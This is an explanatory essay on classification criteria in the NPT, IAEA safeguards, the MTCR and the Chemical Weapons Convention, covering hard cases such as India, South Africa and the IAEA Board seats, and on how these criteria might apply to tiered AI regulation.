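# How arms control classifies states and items: criteria in nuclear, missile and chemical agreements, and their use for AI tiers

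## What a classification criterion is and what it decides

In arms control, governments agree to limit weapons, the materials and equipment used to make them, or the activities that lead to them. Few arms control agreements impose the same duties on every country and every object. The main nuclear treaty bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Governments that control missile exports refuse almost every request for one class of rocket but are more flexible about other missile equipment. A classification criterion is the test that decides which class a state, an item or an activity falls into. If the test measures something, the threshold is the value at which a case moves from one class to the next. A tier is a class whose members share the same obligations, and graduation is a state's move from one tier to another when it meets a criterion.

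Depending on the agreement, classifying a state or item can lead to a ban, a duty to admit inspectors, a duty to declare a stock or the refusal of an export licence.

### Four regimes and their vocabulary

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, classifies states. The Arms Control Association, in its *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, counts 190 parties, five of them nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. In the treaty text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states get them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspection of all their peaceful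 nuclear material. Both classes keep the right to civil nuclear energy and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose system of accounting and inspection is called safeguards. Their work concerns uranium and plutonium, which each have several isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in mass. Fissile material consists of isotopes, such as uranium-235 and plutonium-239, that neutrons of any energy can split, even slow ones. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, so enough fissile material in one place can sustain a chain reaction, which is steady in a reactor and explosive in a bomb. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises this share. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in reactors when uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays, and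 a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel.

The IAEA classifies nuclear material by how much processing it needs before it can be used in a weapon. Direct-use material, such as plutonium or high enriched uranium, can go into an explosive device without further enrichment or transformation in a reactor. Indirect-use material, such as natural uranium, needs at least one of those steps first. For each kind, the agency sets a significant quantity, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. It also estimates a conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a device. These values guide how large a diversion inspectors aim to detect, and how soon.

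The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among exporting governments without a treaty. Its partners apply a common policy to a common list, but they do not make licensing decisions as a group (MTCR, 2017). MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines payload as the total mass that a rocket or drone can carry or deliver, excluding anything that keeps it flying. Range is the greatest distance it can travel in stable flight. Category I mainly covers complete systems able to carry 500 kg over 300 km, along with their major subsystems and production facilities. MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set a strong presumption of refusal for these items, whatever the buyer's purpose. Everything else on the list is in Category II, where partners have more latitude. Most of the equipment in that category also has uses outside missiles.

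The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans one kind of weapon for all its members, so it has no privileged class of states. It defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), toxic chemicals and their precursors are weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and their types and quantities fit those purposes. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical.

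The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which group them by factors such as toxicity, past use as weapons and commercial use. The schedules are used for verification, and OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) repeats the convention's warning that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is on none of them, but it is a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to harm people, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains.

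Being on a list still matters. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the convention's verification rules as hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, allows a member to hold chemicals from the strictest list only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and to transfer them only to another member. There is also a residual class for unlisted organic chemicals. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, plants making these chemicals must file declarations once they pass a certain output.

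### States, items and activities

When a regime classifies states, a state's class determines the status of everything it does in the relevant field. A regime that classifies items attaches a duty to the object, and that duty passes to each new owner. Classifications of activities or stocks change more easily, because the same drum of chemicals can change class when its owner plans a different use for it, even if the drum is never moved.

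Nuclear safeguards depend on activities as well as items, so the same uranium at the same enrichment can be treated differently according to its use. A non-nuclear-weapon state may use enriched uranium to power a submarine, since the NPT prohibits explosive devices but not every military use. The state must first notify the IAEA and make an arrangement with it. Ordinary safeguards then do not apply while the uranium is in the submarine's reactor, and they resume when it returns to peaceful use.

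One classification can also limit what another applies to. A state's type of agreement with the IAEA determines which of its nuclear material the item rules cover. A comprehensive agreement, which the NPT requires of non-nuclear-weapon states, covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities. An item-specific agreement covers only the material, plants or equipment that it names. A voluntary offer agreement covers what the IAEA selects from a list of facilities that the state has offered. A kilogram of plutonium in a Japanese civil plant therefore comes under safeguards automatically, while France's voluntary offer agreement covers a similar kilogram only if France has offered the plant and the IAEA has selected it.

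The type of safeguards agreement a state has affects what the IAEA can report about it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's 2024 conclusions about India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the items under safeguards there, while those about the five nuclear-weapon states covered selected facilities. The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities only if the state has both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which widens the agency's access to information and places.

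### Inputs, capabilities, events and purposes

Whatever it classifies, a regime needs evidence, and negotiators have drawn on four kinds.

An input indicator measures the resources needed to make something. The standard example is kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors can weigh and count inputs, often long before anyone builds a weapon, which makes them attractive for early warning. But inspectors can learn little from them about what the owner will make or how well it will work.

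A capability indicator measures what an item can do, such as a missile's range and payload. Capability is closer to the harm that governments fear, but someone has to test or estimate it, and the parties have to agree on how. The MTCR annex, for example, defines payload separately for ballistic missiles, space launchers, sounding rockets (which carry instruments on research flights), cruise missiles and other drones.

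A past event, such as a nuclear test, is easier to establish, and the finding doesn't change over time. But a criterion based on a past event ignores whatever happens later. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and remains outside the NPT's class of nuclear-weapon states, which includes only states that had manufactured and exploded one before 1967.

Purpose comes closest to what most agreements are about, but it is the hardest criterion to observe. Its advantage is broad coverage. The drafters of the CWC wanted to include chemicals that nobody had yet invented, as The Trench points out, and no list or measured property could have covered them.

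In practice, regimes combine these kinds of criteria. To decide whether a chemical belongs on the CWC's strictest schedule, governments weigh whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon (an event), how toxic it is (a capability), whether it is a precursor at the last stage of making a listed agent (an input) and whether it has any real peaceful use (a purpose). One kind of evidence can also stand in for another. Inspectors can check quantities but not intentions, and the convention requires quantities to match the stated purpose. A stock far larger than any laboratory could use therefore counts against the claim that it is for research.

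### Changing the test and applying it

The parties can change a fixed threshold only by amending the agreement itself. The clearest example is the NPT's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states, because under Article VIII any amendment needs the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, among others. A revisable threshold is set in an annex, list or technical document that is easier to update. MTCR partners change their list by consensus, and the March 2024 edition marks one agreed change, to the entry on maraging steel, a very strong alloy.

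Revising a criterion can still be slow or incomplete. The IAEA's Board of Governors, its main decision-making body of member states, can add substances to the definition of special fissionable material, but an addition takes effect for a state with a comprehensive agreement only when that state accepts it. Neptunium-237 is fissile but not in the definition. In 1999 the Board judged its proliferation risk considerably lower than that of uranium or plutonium. Instead of adding it, the Board set up voluntary monitoring of separated neptunium through exchanges of letters between states and the agency.

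Some classifications are automatic, and others require a person or body to exercise judgement. A classification is automatic when anyone with the facts would reach the same answer, as with whether a state exploded a nuclear device before the cutoff date. Much of the MTCR depends on judgement, despite its numerical thresholds. A missile's range and payload put it in Category I more or less automatically, but under the MTCR guidelines the decision to export remains "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government". If a government judges that the buyer intends to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the presumption of refusal extends to any missile, listed or not.

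The IAEA has moved partly from classifying by fixed rules to classifying by judgement. Between 1988 and 1995 it drew up criteria that set the frequency and intensity of inspection by type of facility and by the quantity and type of material, on the premise that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon. Since the early 2000s it has developed approaches for individual states, based on six factors that include the state's nuclear fuel cycle, the quality of its own accounting and its cooperation with inspectors. At certain facilities, a state with a clean overall finding can receive lighter inspection than the older criteria would have required. This directs effort where the agency thinks it is needed, but it depends on trust in the agency's judgement. The IAEA seems aware of this, since it describes the six factors as exhaustive and objectively assessed, and excludes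 judgements about a state's intentions from its analysis of the routes to a weapon.

### Catching the harmless and missing the dangerous

Every criterion puts some harmless cases in the strict class and leaves some dangerous ones out. Moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the MTCR partners lowered the Category I payload threshold, the category would cover more missiles suited to light warheads, but also more research rockets and survey drones. To reduce both errors at once, a regime needs a criterion that matches the danger more closely, or better information about the cases.

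Space rockets are the usual example of a harmless item that a criterion catches. The MTCR guidelines state that they are not meant to impede national space programmes, provided those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. But the MTCR describes satellite launcher technology as virtually identical to ballistic missile technology, so a large enough launcher falls into Category I even if its owner's purpose is peaceful. The partners accept this error because they would otherwise have to take the owner's word about that purpose.

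Some agreements include exemptions. Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) covers a whole family of phosphorus compounds by their structure but exempts the insecticide fonofos. States can ask the IAEA to exempt gram quantities of fissionable material used as sensors in instruments.

Drafters use catch-all rules to cover dangerous items that a list misses. Under the MTCR guidelines, a government must require a licence for an unlisted item once it has told the exporter that the item may be meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction. The purpose test in the CWC also covers unlisted chemicals. Some omissions are deliberate. For example, the MTCR leaves out manned aircraft, although a bomber can carry a nuclear weapon.

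A sound criterion can also fail when the facts needed to apply it are missing. Iraq joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and pursued a secret weapons programme that inspectors did not detect and that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Changing the treaty's classes would not have helped. Governments responded by strengthening inspection, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association.

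How much either error matters depends on the consequence. A plant that files an unnecessary declaration loses a few hours of office work. A country that cannot buy a satellite launcher may lose its space programme and will resent the criterion.

### The same vocabulary in AI

People who propose rules for artificial intelligence have borrowed much of this language. A modern AI model acquires its abilities in training, when computers adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOP per second measures a machine's speed.) A capability evaluation tests what the finished model can do, for instance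 whether it can break into a computer network, and the result helps determine which safeguards or duties apply. Training compute is an input indicator, and an evaluation score is a capability indicator.

Proposals use tiers because AI systems and the organisations behind them differ widely. A spam filter and a model that can write attack software are both AI, but rules strict enough for the model would be far too strict for the filter. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and few states host the computing centres used for them, so uniform duties would fall on many companies and states that do nothing that needs regulating. Depending on the proposal, a tier may contain models, developers or countries, and a criterion that works for one of these may not work for the others.

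The four arms control regimes, set out in the same terms, classify as follows.

| Regime | Thing classified | Criterion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | States | Past event: a nuclear explosion before a fixed date | Duty not to pass weapons on, or duty not to acquire them and to accept safeguards |
| IAEA safeguards | Nuclear material | Input: type, form and quantity of material | Scale and timing of inspection |
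| IAEA safeguards | States | Type of safeguards agreement | All peaceful material, named items or selected facilities come under inspection |
| MTCR | Missiles, drones, their parts and technology | Capability: range and payload; also the buyer's purpose | Presumption of refusal, or case-by-case export decision |
| CWC, definition of a weapon | Chemicals, as people hold and use them | Purpose, with matching type and quantity | Prohibition, or permitted use |
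| CWC, schedules | Chemicals | Toxicity, history as a weapon, role as a precursor, peaceful use | Limits on production and transfer; declaration and inspection |

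## States classified by a dated event: the nuclear-weapon state

Article IX(3) of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that has "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device prior to 1 ..." (text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The rest of the article deals with signature and entry into force. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, including any that came close to meeting the definition or exploded its first device after the cutoff date.

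### The words of the definition

The word "manufactured" excludes a state that only has access to another state's weapons. In the 1960s, West German forces had the delivery systems and training to use American warheads in a war, but the United States kept custody of the warheads. West Germany later joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The word "exploded" excludes a state with an untested bomb. It also makes the definition easy to apply, because outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion far more easily than a stored bomb. When the negotiators wrote the definition, nobody disputed which five states met it.

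The phrase "other nuclear explosive device" covers explosives intended for civil engineering, a use that people at the time hoped would prove practical. Brazil wanted to keep the right to develop them. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), a note for American embassies to hand to other governments, justified the refusal on the grounds that the technology is essentially the same as that of a weapon and a civil device could easily become one. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, but this wording covers nuclear explosive devices whatever their stated purpose.

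The only number in the definition is the date. Classification does not depend on how many weapons a state has, whether it still has any, or whether it has joined the treaty. Because the test is a past event, a nuclear-weapon state that dismantled its last warhead would stay in the class, and Article II, which forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from making such weapons, would still not apply to it.

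### How the date got into the treaty

Earlier texts classified states by whether they possessed nuclear weapons, so a state's classification would change when it built a bomb. The UN General Assembly's 1961 resolution on the spread of nuclear weapons referred to countries that already had them. In July 1966 Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the American arms control agency, proposed wording about governments "possessing nuclear weapons" and then tried it out on his Soviet counterpart.

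Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet diplomat, explains in his history *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that without a definition of "nuclear-weapon state", a state could have made nuclear weapons after the treaty took effect and then had only the obligations of a nuclear-weapon state. A state that had promised not to build a bomb could therefore have ended that obligation by building one.

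The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. On 24 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts, with the definition in what was then Article VI. According to the State Department's note, the definition was meant to prevent an increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. The note also justified the cutoff at the start of 1967. Late in 1966 the General Assembly, in Resolution 2149, had urgently appealed to all states to do nothing that might spread nuclear weapons during the negotiations, so the cutoff separated states that had tested before the appeal from any that might test after it.

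The appeal did not bind anyone, so this reasoning was more about fair warning than about law. The date was almost eight months in the past when the draft appeared, so no government could hurry a test to meet it. Any cutoff between China's first test in October 1964 and India's in May 1974 would have produced the same five states.

The safeguards article in the August draft was blank, and the draft dealt with disarmament only in its preamble. The negotiators added provisions on both over the following months. They moved the definition to Article IX but, according to Timerbaev, did not change it.

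### What each class owes

Article I bans the transfer of nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", including alliances, international organisations and other nuclear-weapon states. Its ban on assistance is narrower and covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states in making or acquiring such devices. One nuclear-weapon state may therefore help another to design a warhead, provided it does not transfer a weapon or control over one.

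Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or to seek or accept help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards, and the IAEA plans its inspections partly around set quantities, which a later section explains. Nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept safeguards. To soften this contrast, the United States offered in 1967 to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. The law article *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) records that Britain made a similar offer and the Soviet Union did not.

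Article VI requires both classes to negotiate on disarmament. In practice the burden falls on the five nuclear-weapon states, since they are the only members whose nuclear arsenals the treaty does not prohibit.

The classification also applies to states that never joined the treaty. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from helping "any non-nuclear-weapon State" to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III(2) forbids every party to supply such a state with nuclear material or specialised equipment for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material. India has no obligations under the NPT, but because it is classed as a non-nuclear-weapon state, these rules limit what Russia or France may sell to it.

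### Hard cases

The table sets the date of each state's first nuclear explosion beside the date on which it ratified or joined the treaty.

| State | First nuclear explosion | Ratified or joined | Class under Article IX(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1970 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | 1970 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1968 | Nuclear-weapon state |
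| France | 1960 | 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | 1992 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 1974 | Never | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| North Korea | 2006 | 1985; announced withdrawal in 2003 | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | None declared | Never | Non-nuclear-weapon state |
| South Africa | None | 1991 | Non-nuclear-weapon state |

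China and France counted as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades before they had any obligations under it. China refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory, although it discriminated in China's favour. France did not sign either, but announced that it would behave as the parties did. When both joined in 1992, no one had to negotiate over their status, because they had already qualified through their tests in the 1960s.

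**Israel** shows why an explosion was a convenient criterion for the negotiators to choose. The Arms Control Association estimates that Israel secretly acquired the capability to build a device in about 1967, so close to the cutoff that a definition based on possession might have depended on classified evidence about a few months. Israel has never declared a test, so it can be classified without that evidence.

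**India** first tested a nuclear device more than seven years after the cutoff date. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a record of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi objecting that the treaty would close off India's nuclear option while it had China at its back and Pakistan nearby. Pakistan would not support the treaty unless India did, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

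India nevertheless gained some of the benefits of being classed as a nuclear-weapon state. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of governments that coordinate their nuclear exports, normally requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to have safeguards on all its nuclear activities before members sell it reactors or fuel. In September 2008 the group exempted India from this requirement. The exemption removed one of the main commercial consequences of India's legal class without changing the class itself, and the suppliers could grant it by agreement among themselves, without amending the treaty.

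**South Africa** secretly built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. Timerbaev dates its accession to 1990, but the James Martin Center's list of parties and the Arms Control Association both give 10 July 1991, and the treaty list is the better authority. Timerbaev also links South Africa's non-nuclear status to the fact that it never detonated its devices. But it built them in the 1970s and 1980s, so even a test would have come after the treaty's cutoff date and left its status unchanged. The government admitted to the programme only in 1993, after South Africa had correctly joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

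Article IX(3) leaves open whether a new state can inherit the status of an old one. In 1968 Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that the treaty would not stop a federated European state from succeeding to the nuclear status of one of its members. The question arose again when the Soviet Union broke up, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and Kazakhstan also had the Semipalatinsk test site. Governments settled it in a separate agreement, the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, in which the three committed to joining the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia kept the Soviet Union's place as a nuclear-weapon state.

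North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that the one remaining day of notice was enough. Governments still dispute whether this was lawful. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies includes North Korea and counts 191 parties, while the Arms Control Association excludes it and counts 190. The dispute affects whether North Korea is breaking Article II, but not its class, because it first tested in 2006, after the treaty's cutoff date.

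### Why the class is closed

Admitting India as a nuclear-weapon state, for example, would require amending Article IX(3) under the procedure in Article VIII. Any party may propose an amendment. If at least a third of the parties (64 of 191) ask for a conference, the three governments that keep the treaty documents must call one. The amendment then needs at least 96 votes, a majority of all the parties and not only of those present. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulated. Some of the Board's 35 members hold their seats because they are among the most advanced in nuclear technology, a criterion that the next section examines. Some thirty or more governments can therefore each block a change.

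After approval, the amendment would take effect only once a majority of the parties, again including all the states with a veto, had ratified it, and then only for the parties that had ratified. The August 1967 draft would have bound every party at that point. The final text protects states from amendments they dislike, but it works badly for a change of class. If a new date brought India into the nuclear class, India would be a nuclear-weapon state to the parties that had ratified the amendment and a non-nuclear-weapon state to the rest.

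Only parties can propose or approve amendments, so India has no vote. It could become a party only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons first. The parties have kept to this condition. The chair's summary of the 2024 preparatory committee's discussion, a United Nations document, records a call on states outside the treaty to join without preconditions "as non-nuclear-weapon States".

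In March 1966 the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) proposed including amendment and review clauses in the treaty. Timerbaev reports that non-nuclear states saw these clauses as ways to reduce or even end the division into haves and have-nots. The Soviet Union feared that outcome. In December 1966 it suggested wording to ensure that a review conference would not weaken the basic obligations of either class, and a year later Moscow instructed its delegation to drop the idea of a conference every five years. A Swedish compromise let a majority of parties call further conferences, but these can only review how the treaty is working and cannot change it.

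A state also cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by withdrawing from it. Article X allows withdrawal on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put a state's supreme interests at risk. Shortly before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", with everything ready for a bomb, then withdraw and build one quickly. Withdrawal frees the state from Article II for the future, but if the state rejoined, it would again be classified as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

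### The charge of discrimination

Critics object to the treaty's unequal duties and to its criterion for nuclear-weapon status. The definition gives that status to states that tested early and ignores security needs, population and good conduct. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and Italy complained of "second-class status" for the non-nuclear countries. Australia's prime minister did not want to give up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years when nobody could know how the region would develop. These governments were American allies or friendly to the United States, and most eventually signed, but they objected to accepting permanent inferiority in exchange for uncertain benefits.

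In August 1966 Fisher suggested limiting the treaty to a renewable term of five or ten years, partly because potential nuclear states would accept this more easily than giving up nuclear weapons forever. Italy and West Germany pressed for a limited duration into 1967. The superpowers preferred a treaty without an end date, and the compromise was a conference after 25 years that could extend the treaty for a fixed period, for several periods or indefinitely. In 1995 the parties chose indefinite extension. Many developing countries feared that this would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals for good, and they accepted it together with disarmament principles and a stronger review process.

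How serious the inequality is therefore depends largely on Article VI. The five states' privilege is temporary if they are disarming, but otherwise it is a permanent right for the states that armed first. The article is vague enough to support either reading, and the journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted by the National Security Archive, found it "amazing that anyone ever took it seriously". In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. According to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and some countries are modernising or enlarging their stockpiles. Frustrated governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has no privileged class.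 In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, but the five oppose it.

### The case for keeping it closed

Defenders of the fixed date can concede that it is arbitrary and still argue that an open class would be worse. If any state could join the class by exploding a device, a test would release it from Article II and compulsory safeguards, and the treaty would give its largest benefit for the act it was meant to prevent. A future cutoff would also be dangerous, because it would give every undecided government a deadline for testing. With a past cutoff, a new test brings no legal advantage. An AI treaty that fixed its tiers by date would face the same choice between a past and a future cutoff.

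This argument is a reason not to enlarge the class, but it does not justify the privileges of the states already inside. It also has weaknesses as a case for keeping the class closed. A government that wants nuclear weapons because it fears a neighbour, as India did, will not give them up for lack of a legal title. Because the class is closed, nuclear-armed outsiders can join the treaty only by disarming first. India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed out, so they have no obligation under Article VI and no safeguards on their military programmes. The 2008 exemption also showed other governments that a state could test, wait and regain access to nuclear trade, although India's 34-year wait may be long enough to discourage imitation.

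Fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s. American intelligence warned then that as many as 15 countries had reasons to acquire them. By the National Security Archive's count, only five more have done so since the treaty opened for signature, and one of those gave them up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with averting a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Such claims rest on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The political scientist Etel Solingen, cited by the National Security Archive, allows the regime some successes but argues that leaders' concern for their own political survival at home may have mattered more. Even if the treaty deserves most of the credit, safeguards, alliances and export controls worked alongside the closed class of nuclear-weapon states, and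 nobody has isolated the effect of the cutoff date.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The eleventh Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. It did not change Article IX(3), and the reported disputes were about the obligations of each class of state, not its membership.

The sharpest dispute concerned Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted that the draft say Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already prohibits this for Iran unless it withdraws from the treaty. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. In Iran's view, states with nuclear weapons were attacking one without them while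 demanding that it alone make a new promise.

The nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession among the passages that the fourth revision removed or weakened. This change mattered most to the discrimination debate because the principle addressed the fear developing countries expressed in 1995. The conference president never put the text forward for adoption, so omitting the principle has no legal effect.

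References to North Korea disappeared too. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this to Russian pressure, despite South Korean objections. The omission does not make North Korea a nuclear-weapon state, since only an amendment could do that, but it makes the non-nuclear label matter less in practice.

Under the final draft, the next conference would also have held structured discussions of the national reports that nuclear-weapon states submit, a modest new duty for those states alone. On the last day the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected and the proposal failed. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

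## States classified by technical capacity

A state's class under Article IX(3) of the NPT is fixed, but its technical capacity can change, so a rule based on capacity needs someone to measure it and a date for measuring. Nuclear agreements use capacity to fill seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors, to decide whose ratification a test-ban treaty needs, and to exempt states with little nuclear material from most inspection.

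### Seats for the most advanced

The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the IAEA's founding treaty, uses technical capacity to fill some of the 35 seats on the agency's Board. Article VI.A.1 tells the outgoing Board to designate the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of source materials, mainly natural uranium and thorium. The Statute also lists eight world regions, and the Board adds the most advanced member from each region that has none of the ten. The Board designates 13 members this way every year and can choose the same states again. It must do so at least sixty days before the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members. The Conference elects the other 22 Board members for two years and cannot re-elect them immediately.

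The Statute does not define "most advanced" or name an outside assessor. Governments on the Board judge the candidates, and many of these governments are candidates themselves. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board drawn from the agency's archives, Egypt argued during the 1956 drafting talks that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. The Statute requires no such proof. By 1969 the United States was describing the holders of designated seats as "de facto permanent members".

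The test ranks states against each other, so in principle a state could lose its place when another overtook it. Governments have usually avoided this by adding places. The original Statute reserved five for the world's most advanced members. An amendment raised the number to nine in 1973, when West Germany and Italy took designated seats. When China joined the agency in 1984, the Board recommended a tenth place "unanimously and even without any discussion". By then, a proposal to give more elected seats to Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had been stuck for seven years. IAEA (2022) dates the amendment adding the tenth place to 1989, but China has held a designated seat since 1984.

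### Attempts to measure advancement

Several governments wanted to replace judgement with numerical criteria. In 1969 Belgium proposed counting installed nuclear power and fuel-cycle activity. In 1982 Spain suggested giving designated seats to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, using data the agency had verified. In 1988 a working group tried dividing the Board's seats in six ways: by number of member states, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium and thorium production, and financial contributions. It concluded that this showed "the futility of adopting any single factor".

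An expert group set up in 1995 came closer, broadly agreeing on a list of criteria but not on how much each should count. In 1997 the Board's chair proposed adopting the list as non-binding guidelines, in a package that would also have enlarged the Board and assigned every member state to a region, but the package failed. In 1999 the General Conference approved a different amendment, which would raise the number of designated seats to 18 and of elected seats to 25. It is still not in force, because two-thirds of the members must accept it and 90 per cent of those voting must support a list of states by region.

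The weight given to each criterion can change which state gets the seat. South Africa now holds the designated seat for Africa, but according to an opinion article on the Africa Energy Portal, it could lose the seat if Egypt's planned 4,800 megawatts of reactors start running. South Africa's Koeberg plant has about 1,800 megawatts, so Egypt would lead on generating capacity. South Africa would still lead on uranium production, which the Statute also mentions. The Statute does not specify which should count for more.

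### South Africa and Egypt in 1977

Africa's seat has already changed hands once, in a case that raises the question of whether the Board's judgement is technical. The Board had designated South Africa every year since 1957, but in September 1976 the General Conference asked it to reconsider. The resolution, in the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), objected to apartheid, the country's system of racial rule, and noted that South Africa had no co-operation with the rest of Africa on peaceful nuclear energy. On this view, a government isolated from the continent could not represent it. The resolution did not question South Africa's nuclear technology.

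South Africa replied on the same day in a letter, which the IAEA circulated as *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976). South Africa argued that only nuclear technology, source materials and geography were relevant, and that the General Conference could not add other criteria. The wording of the Statute favours this argument. Article VI calls for "equitable representation" in connection with the elected seats, while the test for designated seats is advancement. But the regional rule is meant to represent each part of the world, so there was some basis for asking whether the member chosen could speak for its region.

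In June 1977 the Board voted 19 to 13, with one abstention, to designate Egypt. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes Egypt's nuclear programme as very modest and says it produced no uranium. South Africa was a major uranium producer. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984) records that it also had a 20-megawatt research reactor and a pilot enrichment plant that had been running since 1971. South Africa's delegate told the General Conference that the Board had acted illegally and that nobody had even suggested his country did not qualify, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1978). He was an interested party, but Fischer's account supports him on the technical comparison.

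In its 1984 report, the IAEA kept the language of the Statute, stating that the Board had designated Egypt in place of South Africa "as the most advanced Member State for the area of Africa". South Africa's technical lead had meanwhile grown with the start-up of the first Koeberg reactor. South Africa regained the seat in 1995, with Egypt's agreement, after a democratic government took office. Politics explains both the loss and the return far better than any change in technical rank.

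The criterion had kept South Africa on the Board for twenty years, despite much criticism of apartheid, so one vote does not make it meaningless. But it worked only while most governments on the Board were willing to apply it, and a majority could override it without amending the Statute.

Removing South Africa also had drawbacks. Its delegate warned that countries would take the decision into account when setting their nuclear policies. In the same speech he denied that his government had or intended to develop a nuclear explosive, but it went on to build six. The Board had excluded a state whose programme it had strong reasons to watch, though nobody can say whether a seat would have made the programme easier to monitor.

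### A list of reactor owners that became a veto

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators wanted it to bind every state that might test, including India, Israel and Pakistan. As long as those three countries remained free to test, Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing. The negotiators chose a neutral-looking criterion based on technical capacity, and applied it once, rather than naming the states that worried them.

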